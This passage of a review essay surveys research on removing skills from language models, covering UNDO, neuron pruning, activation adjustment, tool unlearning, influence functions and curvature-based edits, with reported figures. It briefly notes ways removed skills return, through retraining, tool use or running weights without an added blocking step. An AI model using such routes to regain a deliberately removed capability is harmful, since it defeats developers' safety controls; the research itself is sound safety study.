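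The likely reason is that many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. Training that starts from the original weights probably settles on a set close to them, where a small adjustment hides the answers but leaves the parts that compute them intact. Retraining then only has to undo the adjustment. A network that starts from random weights has no such parts, and training on the teacher's outputs would not create them. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment measures how fast the skill returns and not what the weights compute. Even if it is wrong, a model can agree with a filtered baseline on practically every output and still contain the skill, and most unlearning methods do not achieve even that level of agreement.

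In practice a developer who wants to unlearn something has no filtered baseline to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore tried three standard methods in its place. Gradient difference runs the training update backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set. MaxEnt trains the model to treat all tokens as equally likely when it reads the forget set. RMU, the method from the biology experiments, scrambles the model's internal activity. The arithmetic results show what each method cost:

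| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.75% |
| MaxEnt, gentlest setting tried | 86.0% | 12.75% |
| MaxEnt, setting chosen | 79.5% | 1.25% |
| Gradient difference, a middle setting | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| RMU, setting chosen | 61.5% | 6.75% |

At its gentlest setting, MaxEnt removed most of the model's multiplication skill, lowering its score by 74 percentage points while lowering addition and subtraction by only 1.5. Removing another 11.5 points of multiplication lowered addition and subtraction by a further 6.5. RMU damaged addition and subtraction far more than it had damaged general knowledge in the biology experiments, perhaps because addition and multiplication problems look so much alike. Korean and English were easier to separate. MaxEnt raised the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token,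 from 3.47 to 12.38 on Korean, about the loss of a model that treats every token as equally likely. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

MaxEnt removed multiplication in only ten training steps, which suggests that it suppressed the skill rather than erasing it, and retraining quickly restored it. The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a fresh network, using the same mix of text as in pretraining. That text still contained multiplication problems with their answers, but the student learned to match the teacher's predictions instead of the text, and the teacher's predictions on those problems contained almost nothing about how to multiply. The students resisted retraining much better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as the filtered baseline. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher had kept more multiplication and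 lost more addition before distillation.

The arithmetic model may have memorised a times table rather than learned a general skill. The multiplication problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, which allows only 400 ordered pairs, and the researchers generated a million arithmetic questions, so the model must have seen nearly every pair many times in various wordings. A general procedure for multiplying unfamiliar numbers might be harder to remove, or might share more with addition. Korean is the better example of a skill, because nobody can memorise every sentence in a language, although part of knowing a language is knowing its words.

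### Damaging a model and repairing it

Distilling into a fresh network costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues looked for something cheaper and found that the student does not have to start from nothing. Their recipe, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), has three steps. The developer first unlearns the skill by an ordinary method, then damages a copy of the resulting model, and finally repairs the copy by training it to match the undamaged one. The damage follows the formula

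$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the weights after unlearning and $N$ for random weights of the kind a new network starts with. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to give up, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the copy is a new network. Repair stops when the copy has regained 95 per cent of the undamaged model's performance on the retained ability, or when it has gone through the pretraining data once.

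The wanted ability comes back because the teacher still displays it. The unwanted one suffers the same damage, but no training signal repairs it.

Lee and colleagues scored each repaired model's robustness by its performance after retraining, on a scale where the model that was only unlearned is 0 and the filtered baseline is 1. More damage made models more robust but took longer to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with damage, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the gain was small unless $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. Adding noise mattered less than shrinking the old weights, and the method can work without noise ($\beta = 0$).

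At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered baseline's robustness with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed to train that baseline. It reduces labelling even more. Filtering requires a judgement on every document in the pretraining data, while UNDO needs labelled examples amounting to about 0.01 per cent of that data, because the repair can use unlabelled text. Needing fewer labels would matter a great deal for a skill that appears throughout the data. UNDO saves computation only for a developer who already has the model. A developer who has not yet trained it would do better to filter, where possible, because UNDO requires computation on top of the first training run.

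Developers may avoid some of that cost in practice because they already routinely distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues point out that applying unlearning to the large model first would add little expense.

UNDO also resisted retraining better than two earlier methods designed to do so. One makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, and the other adds noise to its internal activity on unwanted text. Both became much less effective under longer attacks, while UNDO remained effective.

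These advantages mostly disappeared on a model pretrained by someone else. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security. UNDO made the unlearning more robust, but its trade-off between robustness and general ability was about the same as for rival methods. The model scored 55 per cent on the MMLU exam before treatment and 49 per cent after mild damage ($\alpha = 0.25$). At $\alpha = 0.35$ it recovered only to 37 per cent, and at 0.6, the value that had worked well for Korean and arithmetic, it stayed at 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to having too little repair data. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of Google's training data for the model, whereas repairing the toy models at $\alpha = 0.6$ had taken 20 to 35 per cent of their pretraining data.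 A company with the original data and far more computing power should do better, but nobody has shown by how much for a model of useful size.

### Programming

Programming is more like the abilities that raise safety concerns than school arithmetic is, because no list of problems could cover all of it. Code is also easy to find in a collection of documents. Pochinkov and Schoots chose programming for *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) because good datasets exist and experiments with it carry little risk. They expected their method to extend to harmful skills such as manipulation.

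Their method, selective pruning, deletes the neurons that are most active on the forget set $F$ relative to the retain set $R$. If $z_n(d)$ is the activity of neuron $n$ on an item $d$, then

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(F,n)}{I(R,n)+\epsilon}, \qquad I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z_n(d)|,$$

with $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring 2 per cent of neurons, recomputed the scores, and repeated the process. Earlier work had found that when one part of a network stops working, another part often takes over its task, so a single round of deletion can miss the understudies.

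In the 6.7-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT model, next-token prediction accuracy fell by about 80 per cent on code, but also by 20 per cent on general text. When removal stopped at a 5 per cent loss on general text, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35 per cent. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, may also make skills easier to remove. OPT and two other model families trained with dropout were easier to prune selectively than Pythia, which was trained without it. This surprised Pochinkov and Schoots, who had expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons. The families differ in other ways too, but if dropout is the cause, a developer could use it before knowing which skills to target.

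Pochinkov and Schoots thought that deleting neurons was more likely than other methods to eradicate a behaviour, but they did not run a relearning test because retraining was too expensive. *Effective Skill Unlearning*, a later paper by Li and colleagues, covered Python, school mathematics and reading in seven languages, and used selective pruning for comparison. Pruning removed mathematics while preserving Python fairly well. When Li and colleagues tried to remove Python and preserve mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing as little as 0.01 per cent of their neurons. They suspect that the two skills share neurons, and in a small Gemma model they found individual neurons that responded to both programming keywords and numbers.

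Neuron Adjust, the gentler of their two methods, leaves such neurons in place and changes their activity while the model runs. It first records each neuron's typical values on the skill to forget and on the skill to keep, and summarises each set as a normal distribution, with means $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$ and standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_r$. During use, suppose a neuron takes a value $v$ that is more likely under the forget distribution. With a probability that grows with the strength of this evidence, the method replaces it with

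$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

The new value is as far from the mean as the old one was, but on the opposite side, using the mean and scale of the skill to keep. Li and colleagues applied this to between 0.5 and 3 per cent of neurons for mathematics and Python. Adjusting more neurons caused more forgetting, with little effect on MMLU and a slight loss of the programming ability they wanted to keep.

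The stronger scores came from Key Space Detection, which draws a box around one type of query in the model's internal space. The box contains every vector whose components each lie within $\alpha$ standard deviations of the average for the forget set. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in UNDO.) In one eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a box of 15 standard deviations contained nearly all the school mathematics questions, and no programming questions fell inside until the box grew past 20. Whenever a query's vector falls inside the box, the system stops the model and returns the fixed message "Your query is not valid."

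Li and colleagues used it to block both skills at once in Llama-3-70B. Accuracy fell from 61.1 to 0.5 per cent on a standard set of short Python problems and from 47.5 to 8.1 per cent on school mathematics. The MMLU score went from 64.9 to 64.8. The skills stay intact, as with Neuron Adjust, so anyone with the weights can recover them by running the model without the added step.

The language experiments show how much such results depend on the form of the questions. Li and colleagues used passages from a reading test, in one language at a time, as the forget set. Neuron Adjust did well at removing English, Spanish and Hindi, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged other languages. With either method, removing any of the languages lowered the MMLU score by less than 5 per cent. MMLU is an exam in English, and a model that had lost English could hardly have passed it.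 The methods had probably blocked something much narrower, such as answering questions about a passage in the style of that reading test.

*Effective Skill Unlearning* includes no relearning test, and for Key Space Detection there would be nothing to relearn, because it leaves the weights unchanged. *Reveal and Release* (2025) makes a more serious attempt at removal by changing the weights. It also addresses a practical obstacle to unlearning skills, the shortage of labelled examples of what to forget. It gives the original model a set of programming problems and uses the model's own answers as the forget set, with school mathematics as the retain set. Afterwards, the model solved none of the problems on a stricter version of the Python test but kept its mathematical ability. Another training method in the comparison slightly improved the model's programming.

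Having the model generate its own examples is promising for abilities that nobody has catalogued, although someone must still think of prompts that bring the ability out. The score of zero is harder to interpret. The stricter test runs each program through 35 times as many checks, so it catches programs that pass by luck. But it does not vary the form of the request much, so a zero could mean either that the model has lost the ability to program or that it has learned to fail at this kind of question.

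### Individual tools

Many language models can use other software. The model writes a call to a tool, such as a calculator or a weather service, in a fixed format, and a separate program carries it out. Developers often teach this by fine-tuning the model on sample requests paired with the correct calls. They may later want the model to stop using a particular tool, for instance because the tool has become insecure or out of date.

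Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, argue that removing a model's ability to use a tool differs from removing documents. Rephrasing a memorised passage may be enough to satisfy somebody worried about copyright, but a model that rewords a tool call can still use the tool. Their method, ToolDelete, relies on the version of the model from before the tool training. They give this earlier model requests that involve the unwanted tools and train the current model to answer as it does, while continuing to train the current model on correct calls for the other tools.

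A further step protects general ability. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the earlier model and $\theta_R$ for those of an untrained network, the difference between them points roughly in the direction of everything the model learned before it learned tools. ToolDelete adds a multiple of it to the finished weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda(\theta_0 - \theta_R).$$

In the main experiment, Cheng and Amiri started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned 495 tools and deleted a random fifth of them. They tried two versions of their method, one that trains the model on the new answers and one that trains it to prefer the new answers to the old ones. They measured general ability as the average score on four tests, which cover science, reasoning, following instructions and factual knowledge.

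| Model | Deleted tools | Remaining tools | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7 | 73.1 | 24.1 |
| Retrained without the deleted tools | 38.5 | 71.8 | 21.3 |
| Unlearning by prompt only | 58.3 | 74.8 | 7.3 |
| ToolDelete, simple training | 30.5 | 72.1 | 23.6 |
| ToolDelete, preference training | 28.7 | 75.1 | 23.1 |

ToolDelete cut the model's success with the chosen tools by more than half and hardly changed its success with the rest. All parts of the method contributed. Without the training on tool-free answers, the score on deleted tools stayed at about 65. Without practice on the remaining tools, the model scored 40.2 on them after simple training. On a separate test set, the original model scored 60.0, and the simple version of ToolDelete scored 52.7 in one of the paper's tables and 57.7 in another, so the method may have done some wider damage.

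General tool use therefore survived, as Cheng and Amiri intended. The model lost the details of particular tools, so the experiment resembles the removal of facts more than its name suggests. Removing the general ability to call outside software would be a different experiment, with no remaining tools for the model to practise on.

The retrained model never trained on the deleted tools, yet it completed 38.5 per cent of the tasks that involved them, presumably by drawing on its general abilities and its practice with other tools. ToolDelete scored lower, which counts as an error under the strict definition of unlearning. The lower score is an advantage for somebody who wants the tool out of use, but it may also be a sign that the model learned to avoid certain calls instead of losing the ability to make them.

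Cheng and Amiri also tested for leftover traces, using an attack that tries to detect whether a model was trained on a given tool. They had GPT-4 write new questions about the tools in varied formats, so that the test would not simply repeat the training examples. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the attack succeeded 14 per cent of the time against the preference-trained version, 15 per cent against the retrained model, and 21 per cent against a model unlearned by gradient ascent. This is better evidence than the benchmark alone, but it is still a test of outputs, and Lee and colleagues had found that a model can match a filtered baseline's outputs and still relearn quickly. Cheng and Amiri left robustness to relearning and to hostile users for later work, and tested only models of about seven billion parameters.

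A model with tools can also regain what its weights have lost. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) found that a model that could no longer recall an unlearned answer could often reconstruct it when run as an agent that could look things up. The proposed remedy adds reinforcement learning in simulated tool environments to train the model to avoid searching for the forgotten material but keep using its tools for other purposes. This training changes the model's disposition, since the model is still able to search. The problem would be worse for some skills than for facts, because a model that has lost multiplication can multiply again as soon as it has a calculator.

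An agent may also store skills outside the model, so changing the weights may not be enough to remove a skill from a deployed agent. *OBLIVION* (2026) studies skills stored as helper programs, memory entries and records of earlier tasks, and tests whether an agent can rebuild a skill from what remains of these after its operator has revoked it.

### Hacking in a released model

At least one developer has tried to weaken a specific skill in a commercial model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with selectively reducing the model's cyber capabilities. At the time, Anthropic was limiting the release of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of that model's hacking ability, and it used Opus 4.7 to test safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests. In the announcement, Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less advanced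 at hacking than Mythos Preview, but did not explain its method for reducing the skill or quantify the method's effect.

The closest thing to a measurement is a comparison with the previous model, Opus 4.6. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi read the system card as showing that the two models had similar hacking ability, although Opus 4.7 was more capable overall and Anthropic reported particular gains in difficult software engineering. A modestly successful intervention would produce this pattern, but so could the many other differences between the two models. The right comparison would be with a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the intervention.

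Results from later models suggest that holding the skill down would take continued effort. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports that, with its safeguards off, the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most hacking tests. Opus 5 did better still, which Anthropic attributes to general gains in capability because it had not trained the model specifically for such tasks. Opus 5 became better at finding flaws in software but remained far behind Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, at exploiting them. Finding and exploiting flaws can evidently improve at different speeds, which gives some reason to hope that a developer could hold back exploitation, the more dangerous of the two.

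### Separable examples and a recognisable format

Researchers could make one collection of examples that displayed each skill and another that did not, because Korean has its own script, Python has its own syntax, and every external tool has a name and a call format. The methods did more damage when the two collections were more alike, as with multiplication and addition, or Python and other programming languages. Hacking is harder to isolate because much of the relevant material is ordinary programming. Pochinkov and Schoots, as well as Li and colleagues, warn that their methods apply only to abilities that a dataset can capture. Li and colleagues add that a skill is hard to remove when another skill that must be kept depends on it.

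A recognisable format makes a skill easier to target, but it also makes it easy to overstate the method's success. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether their pruning removed the principles of programming or only the ability to handle text that looks like code. One could test this by asking the pruned model to describe a sorting procedure in plain English. Similarly, adapting a recipe for three times as many guests requires multiplication but doesn't look like a multiplication problem. Lee and colleagues' word problems partly test for this, but the same templates produced the problems used for unlearning and for testing.

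The format also determines whether anyone can build a filtered baseline. Lee and colleagues could build one because they had generated the arithmetic themselves and had Korean and English in separate collections. For programming, developers would have to remove the code and then decide whether to remove pseudocode, spreadsheet formulas, logic textbooks and forum posts that explain an algorithm in words. Removing all of these might also weaken the model's mathematics, while keeping them would make it easier for the model to relearn programming.

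## Reasoning procedures: what data and which weights they rest on

Removing pseudocode and logic textbooks from a model's training data might also make it worse at mathematics, depending on which documents models learn mathematics from. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each of five million pretraining documents contributed to two models' answers. The models, both from Cohere, had 7 and 35 billion parameters, and each answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

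### Tracing an answer back to documents

The obvious way to measure a document's contribution is to delete it, train the model again and compare. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate the outcome from the finished model. Let $L(x,\theta)$ be the loss on document $x$ of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The influence of the document on the answer is approximately

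$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta).$$

The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on the document moves the weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over all the training data. Multiplying by its inverse makes the weights move further in directions that hardly change the loss on the other documents. The first factor converts this movement into a change in the answer's probability.

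Even with many approximations, ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining. The five million documents are therefore a sample of that data, totalling 2.5 billion tokens.

The factual questions asked for facts such as the height of the tallest mountain. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of these questions. The figure for the larger model was 30 per cent, probably because its questions were more obscure. The mathematical questions asked for two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation, and the models wrote out their working. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 7 per cent of the smaller model's mathematical questions and none of the larger model's. A search of the sample found documents containing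 answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, but these documents had little influence.

The influential documents showed how to do the calculation, usually with different numbers. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, whereas documents that influenced one factual answer mostly did not influence other factual answers. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included explanations of how to calculate a slope, in equations or code. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line. Each document also contributed less to a piece of reasoning than to a factual answer with the same information content.

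This makes procedures harder to filter out than facts. To remove a fact, a developer can look for the documents that state it. But a model learns a procedure a little at a time from many documents, and a filter that caught half of them would leave the other half to demonstrate the same method. Some of these documents also don't look like mathematics. Posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, were ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training data generally. They were similarly over-represented among the documents that made the answers *less* likely, so removing code would probably affect a model's algebra, but it is hard to predict how.

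The same results suggest that removing narrow procedures might be possible. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to other slope questions, but mostly not to other kinds of mathematics questions. Ruis and colleagues found 20 different documents near the top of the influence rankings that taught the slope calculation, so somebody who wanted to remove that skill would at least know what to look for, whereas no comparable set of documents teaches reasoning in general. Rathi and Radford suggested choosing what to filter by its measured influence on an ability. For a broad ability this might work better than filtering by subject matter, but the amount of computation required is a serious obstacle.

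These are estimates of what deletion would do, and Ruis and colleagues checked them by actually deleting data only on a small scale. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from a reading test that involves counting and subtraction. Accuracy was 57 per cent when they left out 2,000 examples at random and 38 per cent when they left out the 2,000 that the method ranked as most influential. The method therefore finds examples that matter for accuracy, at least in fine-tuning.

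Ruis and colleagues also consider the opposite reading of their main result, that the models retrieve their reasoning from a few rare documents that the sample missed. They think this unlikely because the documents they found were plainly relevant, and because the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. It would also be strange if a model needed rare documents to learn subtraction. The study is less informative about the long chains of reasoning that newer models produce, because models learn much of that through reinforcement learning and the study covered only pretraining.

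### Weights that few texts use

Even if a model learns a procedure from too many documents to filter, a developer might still be able to find and delete the weights it uses for that procedure. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire sorted a model's weights by how widely the model uses them.

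Their measure is curvature. If you move the weights of a trained model a small distance $\varepsilon$ in some direction, the loss rises by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\varepsilon^2$, where $c$ is the curvature in that direction. Even a slight change does damage when $c$ is large, but when $c$ is near zero you can change the weights a lot and the model will still predict text about as well as before.

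Earlier research had linked memorisation with *high* curvature, because a model reciting a passage it has memorised word for word is very sensitive to weight changes in certain directions. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so each adds little to an average over many texts, while a mechanism that many texts use adds much more. When curvature is averaged over a large sample, high curvature therefore indicates shared mechanisms, and memorised passages depend more on the remaining, low-curvature directions.

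To apply this to a weight matrix $W$, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded two things, the activity entering the matrix and the gradients at its output. The main directions of variation in the first are vectors $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$, and those in the second are vectors $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. They then rewrote the matrix as a sum of components,

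$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

where the curvature of each component is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the others. They did this in only three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. The edit needs no forget set, although the researchers did use memorised passages to choose the layers.

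| Task | Before the edit | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages from the training data | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Completing memorised historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| The same kind of trivia with an article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| School science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| School mathematics word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
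| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Working out the order of three objects from clues | 56.4% | 60.8% |

Recitation almost disappeared, and the model did noticeably worse on questions it had to answer from memory. It could still use facts it was given, and it kept its scores on most logic tests and improved on a few.

The edit damaged arithmetic as well as factual recall. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model set out the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but when it added the three numbers it got 220 instead of 260.

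This is compatible with the finding that two-step sums draw on documents that demonstrate a method, because a model can learn something from many documents and still store it in weights that it uses for little else. Merullo and colleagues suggest that either the model had memorised small sums or exact calculation needs specialised machinery that other tasks rarely use, but they do not decide between the two explanations. In either case, success in removing multiplication from a model is limited evidence that other procedures can be removed.

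What survived the edit may depend less on whether it was a fact or a form of reasoning than on how often the model uses it. Accuracy on common facts, such as the largest city in a country, barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent in relative terms. A rarely used procedure might be as easy to delete as a rarely used fact, but planning seems to be used often, judging by how frequently it appears in text.

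The edit also works in the wrong direction for removing reasoning, because it deletes low-curvature components, which the model can lose with little harm. To delete general reasoning and keep the facts, a developer would have to target high-curvature components, and high curvature means that changing them makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues did not try this. A finer selection among those components might work, but curvature alone cannot show which ones to delete.

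The study is evidence against the idea that everything in a model depends on everything else, since logic survived the deletion of a great deal of other material. The evidence is only moderately strong, partly because the model already performed poorly on some of the tests. Before the edit, it could keep track of seven shuffled objects only 15.2 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed anything permanently, and they expect that memorised passages would tend to resurface with further training.

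### A skill made of simpler skills

In a real language model, nobody knows in advance which skills depend on which. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) avoided this problem in *On the creation of narrow AI* by inventing a task in which they controlled the dependence. They wanted to make small specialised models, which involves choosing which skills to keep instead of which to remove.

They call the task compositional multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few bits are switches, and each switch $i$ has its own set of positions $I_i$ among the remaining bits $x$. If $S$ is the set of switches that are on, the correct output is

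$$y = \bigoplus_{i\in S}\;\bigoplus_{j\in I_i} x_j,$$

which is 1 if the bits at all those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 if they contain an even number.

Suppose an input has three switches and nine further bits, 101 111 010, with each switch controlling one group of three. The output is the parity of the bits in the groups that are switched on, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. With only the first switch on, there are two ones, so the output is 0. With only the second on, there are three, so the output is 1. With only the third on, there is one, so the output is again 1. With all three on, there are six ones among the nine bits, so the output is 0. A network that has already learned the three single-switch tasks can get the same result by taking the parity of their answers, 0, 1 and 1, instead of working from all nine bits.

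The real experiment had four switches and 64 other bits. Each switch controlled four of those bits, and the network had to discover which ones, so the composite task, with all four switches on, depended on 16 of the 64 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple tasks and the composite task together, and 27 of them learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

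A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions that determine the parity does no better than one that guesses, so it gets no sign that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. The simple tasks therefore help by splitting one infeasible search into four manageable ones. This may not be the full explanation, because networks with a single hidden layer, which have less room to build one result on another, also learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs, though more slowly.

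The networks that failed had been trained on an enormous number of examples of the composite task, and they couldn't learn from them without the simpler skills. Developers might therefore be able to prevent a model from learning a skill, even when nobody can filter out examples of it, by filtering out examples of its component skills. But developers are likely to want the components of a broad skill. Planning a project presumably draws on estimating how long things take and predicting how people will react, and few customers would want a model that could do neither.

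On a less hopeful reading, a model whose developer filtered out the composite skill but kept its components would probably need few examples to learn the skill later. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it mixed simple and composite examples from the start instead of introducing the composite task late.

Michaud and colleagues call the parity task fairly contrived and doubt that effects this strong are common. Developers can train a self-driving car without first training it on internet text. Unlike parity, most real skills also reward partial progress.

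### Pruning one skill and keeping another

Michaud and colleagues used the same task to try separating two skills after training. They trained networks on six switches in two groups of three, with a composite task for each group. The two composite tasks shared no switches or bits, so computing one did not help a network compute the other.

They then tried to keep the first composite task and remove the second. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the loss on the first task, and deleted the neurons whose removal changed it least. Next, they retrained the network on the first task for 1,000 steps, too few to learn it from scratch. They deleted as many neurons as they could while still recovering 98 per cent accuracy on that task.

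A little retraining on the *second* task then often restored some performance on it. Some neurons mattered for tasks in both groups, though the groups were unrelated. The overlap between tasks varied greatly with network width and random starting weights. In some networks, deleting everything the first task didn't need removed the second for good, while in others much of it could still be recovered.

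Because of this variation, a skill that a developer removes cleanly from one model may be harder to remove from a second model with the same design and data, so the developer would have to test each one. The variation also shows that two skills can share neurons by accident, since the tasks did not require sharing and the training did not discourage it.

Accidental sharing turned out to be curable. Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the first composite task alone, with a penalty added to the loss:

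$$\lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}.$$

Here $g$ runs over the neurons, and the inner sum covers all weights into and out of one neuron. The penalty favors eliminating whole neurons over shrinking every weight a little. The training data did not reinforce the second task. After 10,000 steps, the researchers could delete more neurons than before without losing the first task, and they could no longer recover the second at any level of pruning.

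This is stronger evidence against entanglement than anything in the curvature study, but it applies to independent skills. If a network computes a composite task through the simple ones, a penalty on neurons cannot make it lose the simple tasks and keep the composite one.

The results in a language model were less clear. Michaud and colleagues tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, to one that only predicts Python code. Deleting neurons quickly raised the loss, but some retraining on Python lowered it again. For a given model size and amount of data, this worked better than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama. The sparsity penalty made the initial rise in loss less steep, but was less efficient overall than deleting neurons and retraining without the penalty.

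Surprisingly, there seemed to be no set of "Python neurons" to preserve, and it hardly mattered which neurons were deleted. Deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python gave a better start, but after enough retraining, random deletion did about as well. In one comparison, both methods removed half the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions of the activity that passes between layers. When the carefully pruned model had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301.

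A poor choice of what to delete may explain part of this. Testing every neuron separately would have taken too long, so Michaud and colleagues estimated importance from gradients. For neurons, the estimates agreed fairly well with direct tests (a correlation of 0.80). For the dimensions between layers, the correlation was only 0.05, so choosing by estimated importance was hardly better than choosing at random. They also measured only performance on Python, so we don't know how much of their other abilities the pruned models kept.

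The selective pruning by Pochinkov and Schoots, described earlier, damaged performance on code far more than on ordinary text. This need not be a contradiction, because they never retrained their models. A network can rely on particular neurons for a skill and still be able to rebuild that skill from what is left if it is retrained.

### Neurons with one main job

Michaud and colleagues explained the random-pruning result with the then-standard view that networks spread each concept over many neurons and that each neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. In late 2026, several groups challenged the second claim.

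Cammarata, also of Goodfire, made the boldest claim in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs grew outwards from one starting point. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on how one defines a single job.

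Others had reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a model's computations through its neurons takes as few parts as tracing them through sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. One exception is a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

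*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. It reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. The strongly active neurons differ from token to token, so this does not mean that nine-tenths of the neurons are dispensable. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though Tigges and colleagues say that some do have several.

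Two replies on LessWrong questioned how widely these findings apply. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argued that such findings depend on the range of prompts examined, while the behaviour that worries people tends to appear in situations nobody thought to include. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, with the share falling from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent across the Gemma 3 family. But the number they needed rose about twentyfold, so a list of the neurons behind a skill will be longer for a larger model.

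Even if Cammarata is right, skills may still be hard to remove, because a job can need many neurons even when each neuron has only one job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even a single fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons mostly stand for concepts related to the fact. A procedure probably involves more neurons, and each may have one clear role but also be used elsewhere. For example, a model could use a neuron that responds to deadlines both to plan a project and to summarise an email about a late invoice, so deleting it would harm both abilities. The neuron results also leave out attention heads, which very likely contribute to reasoning.

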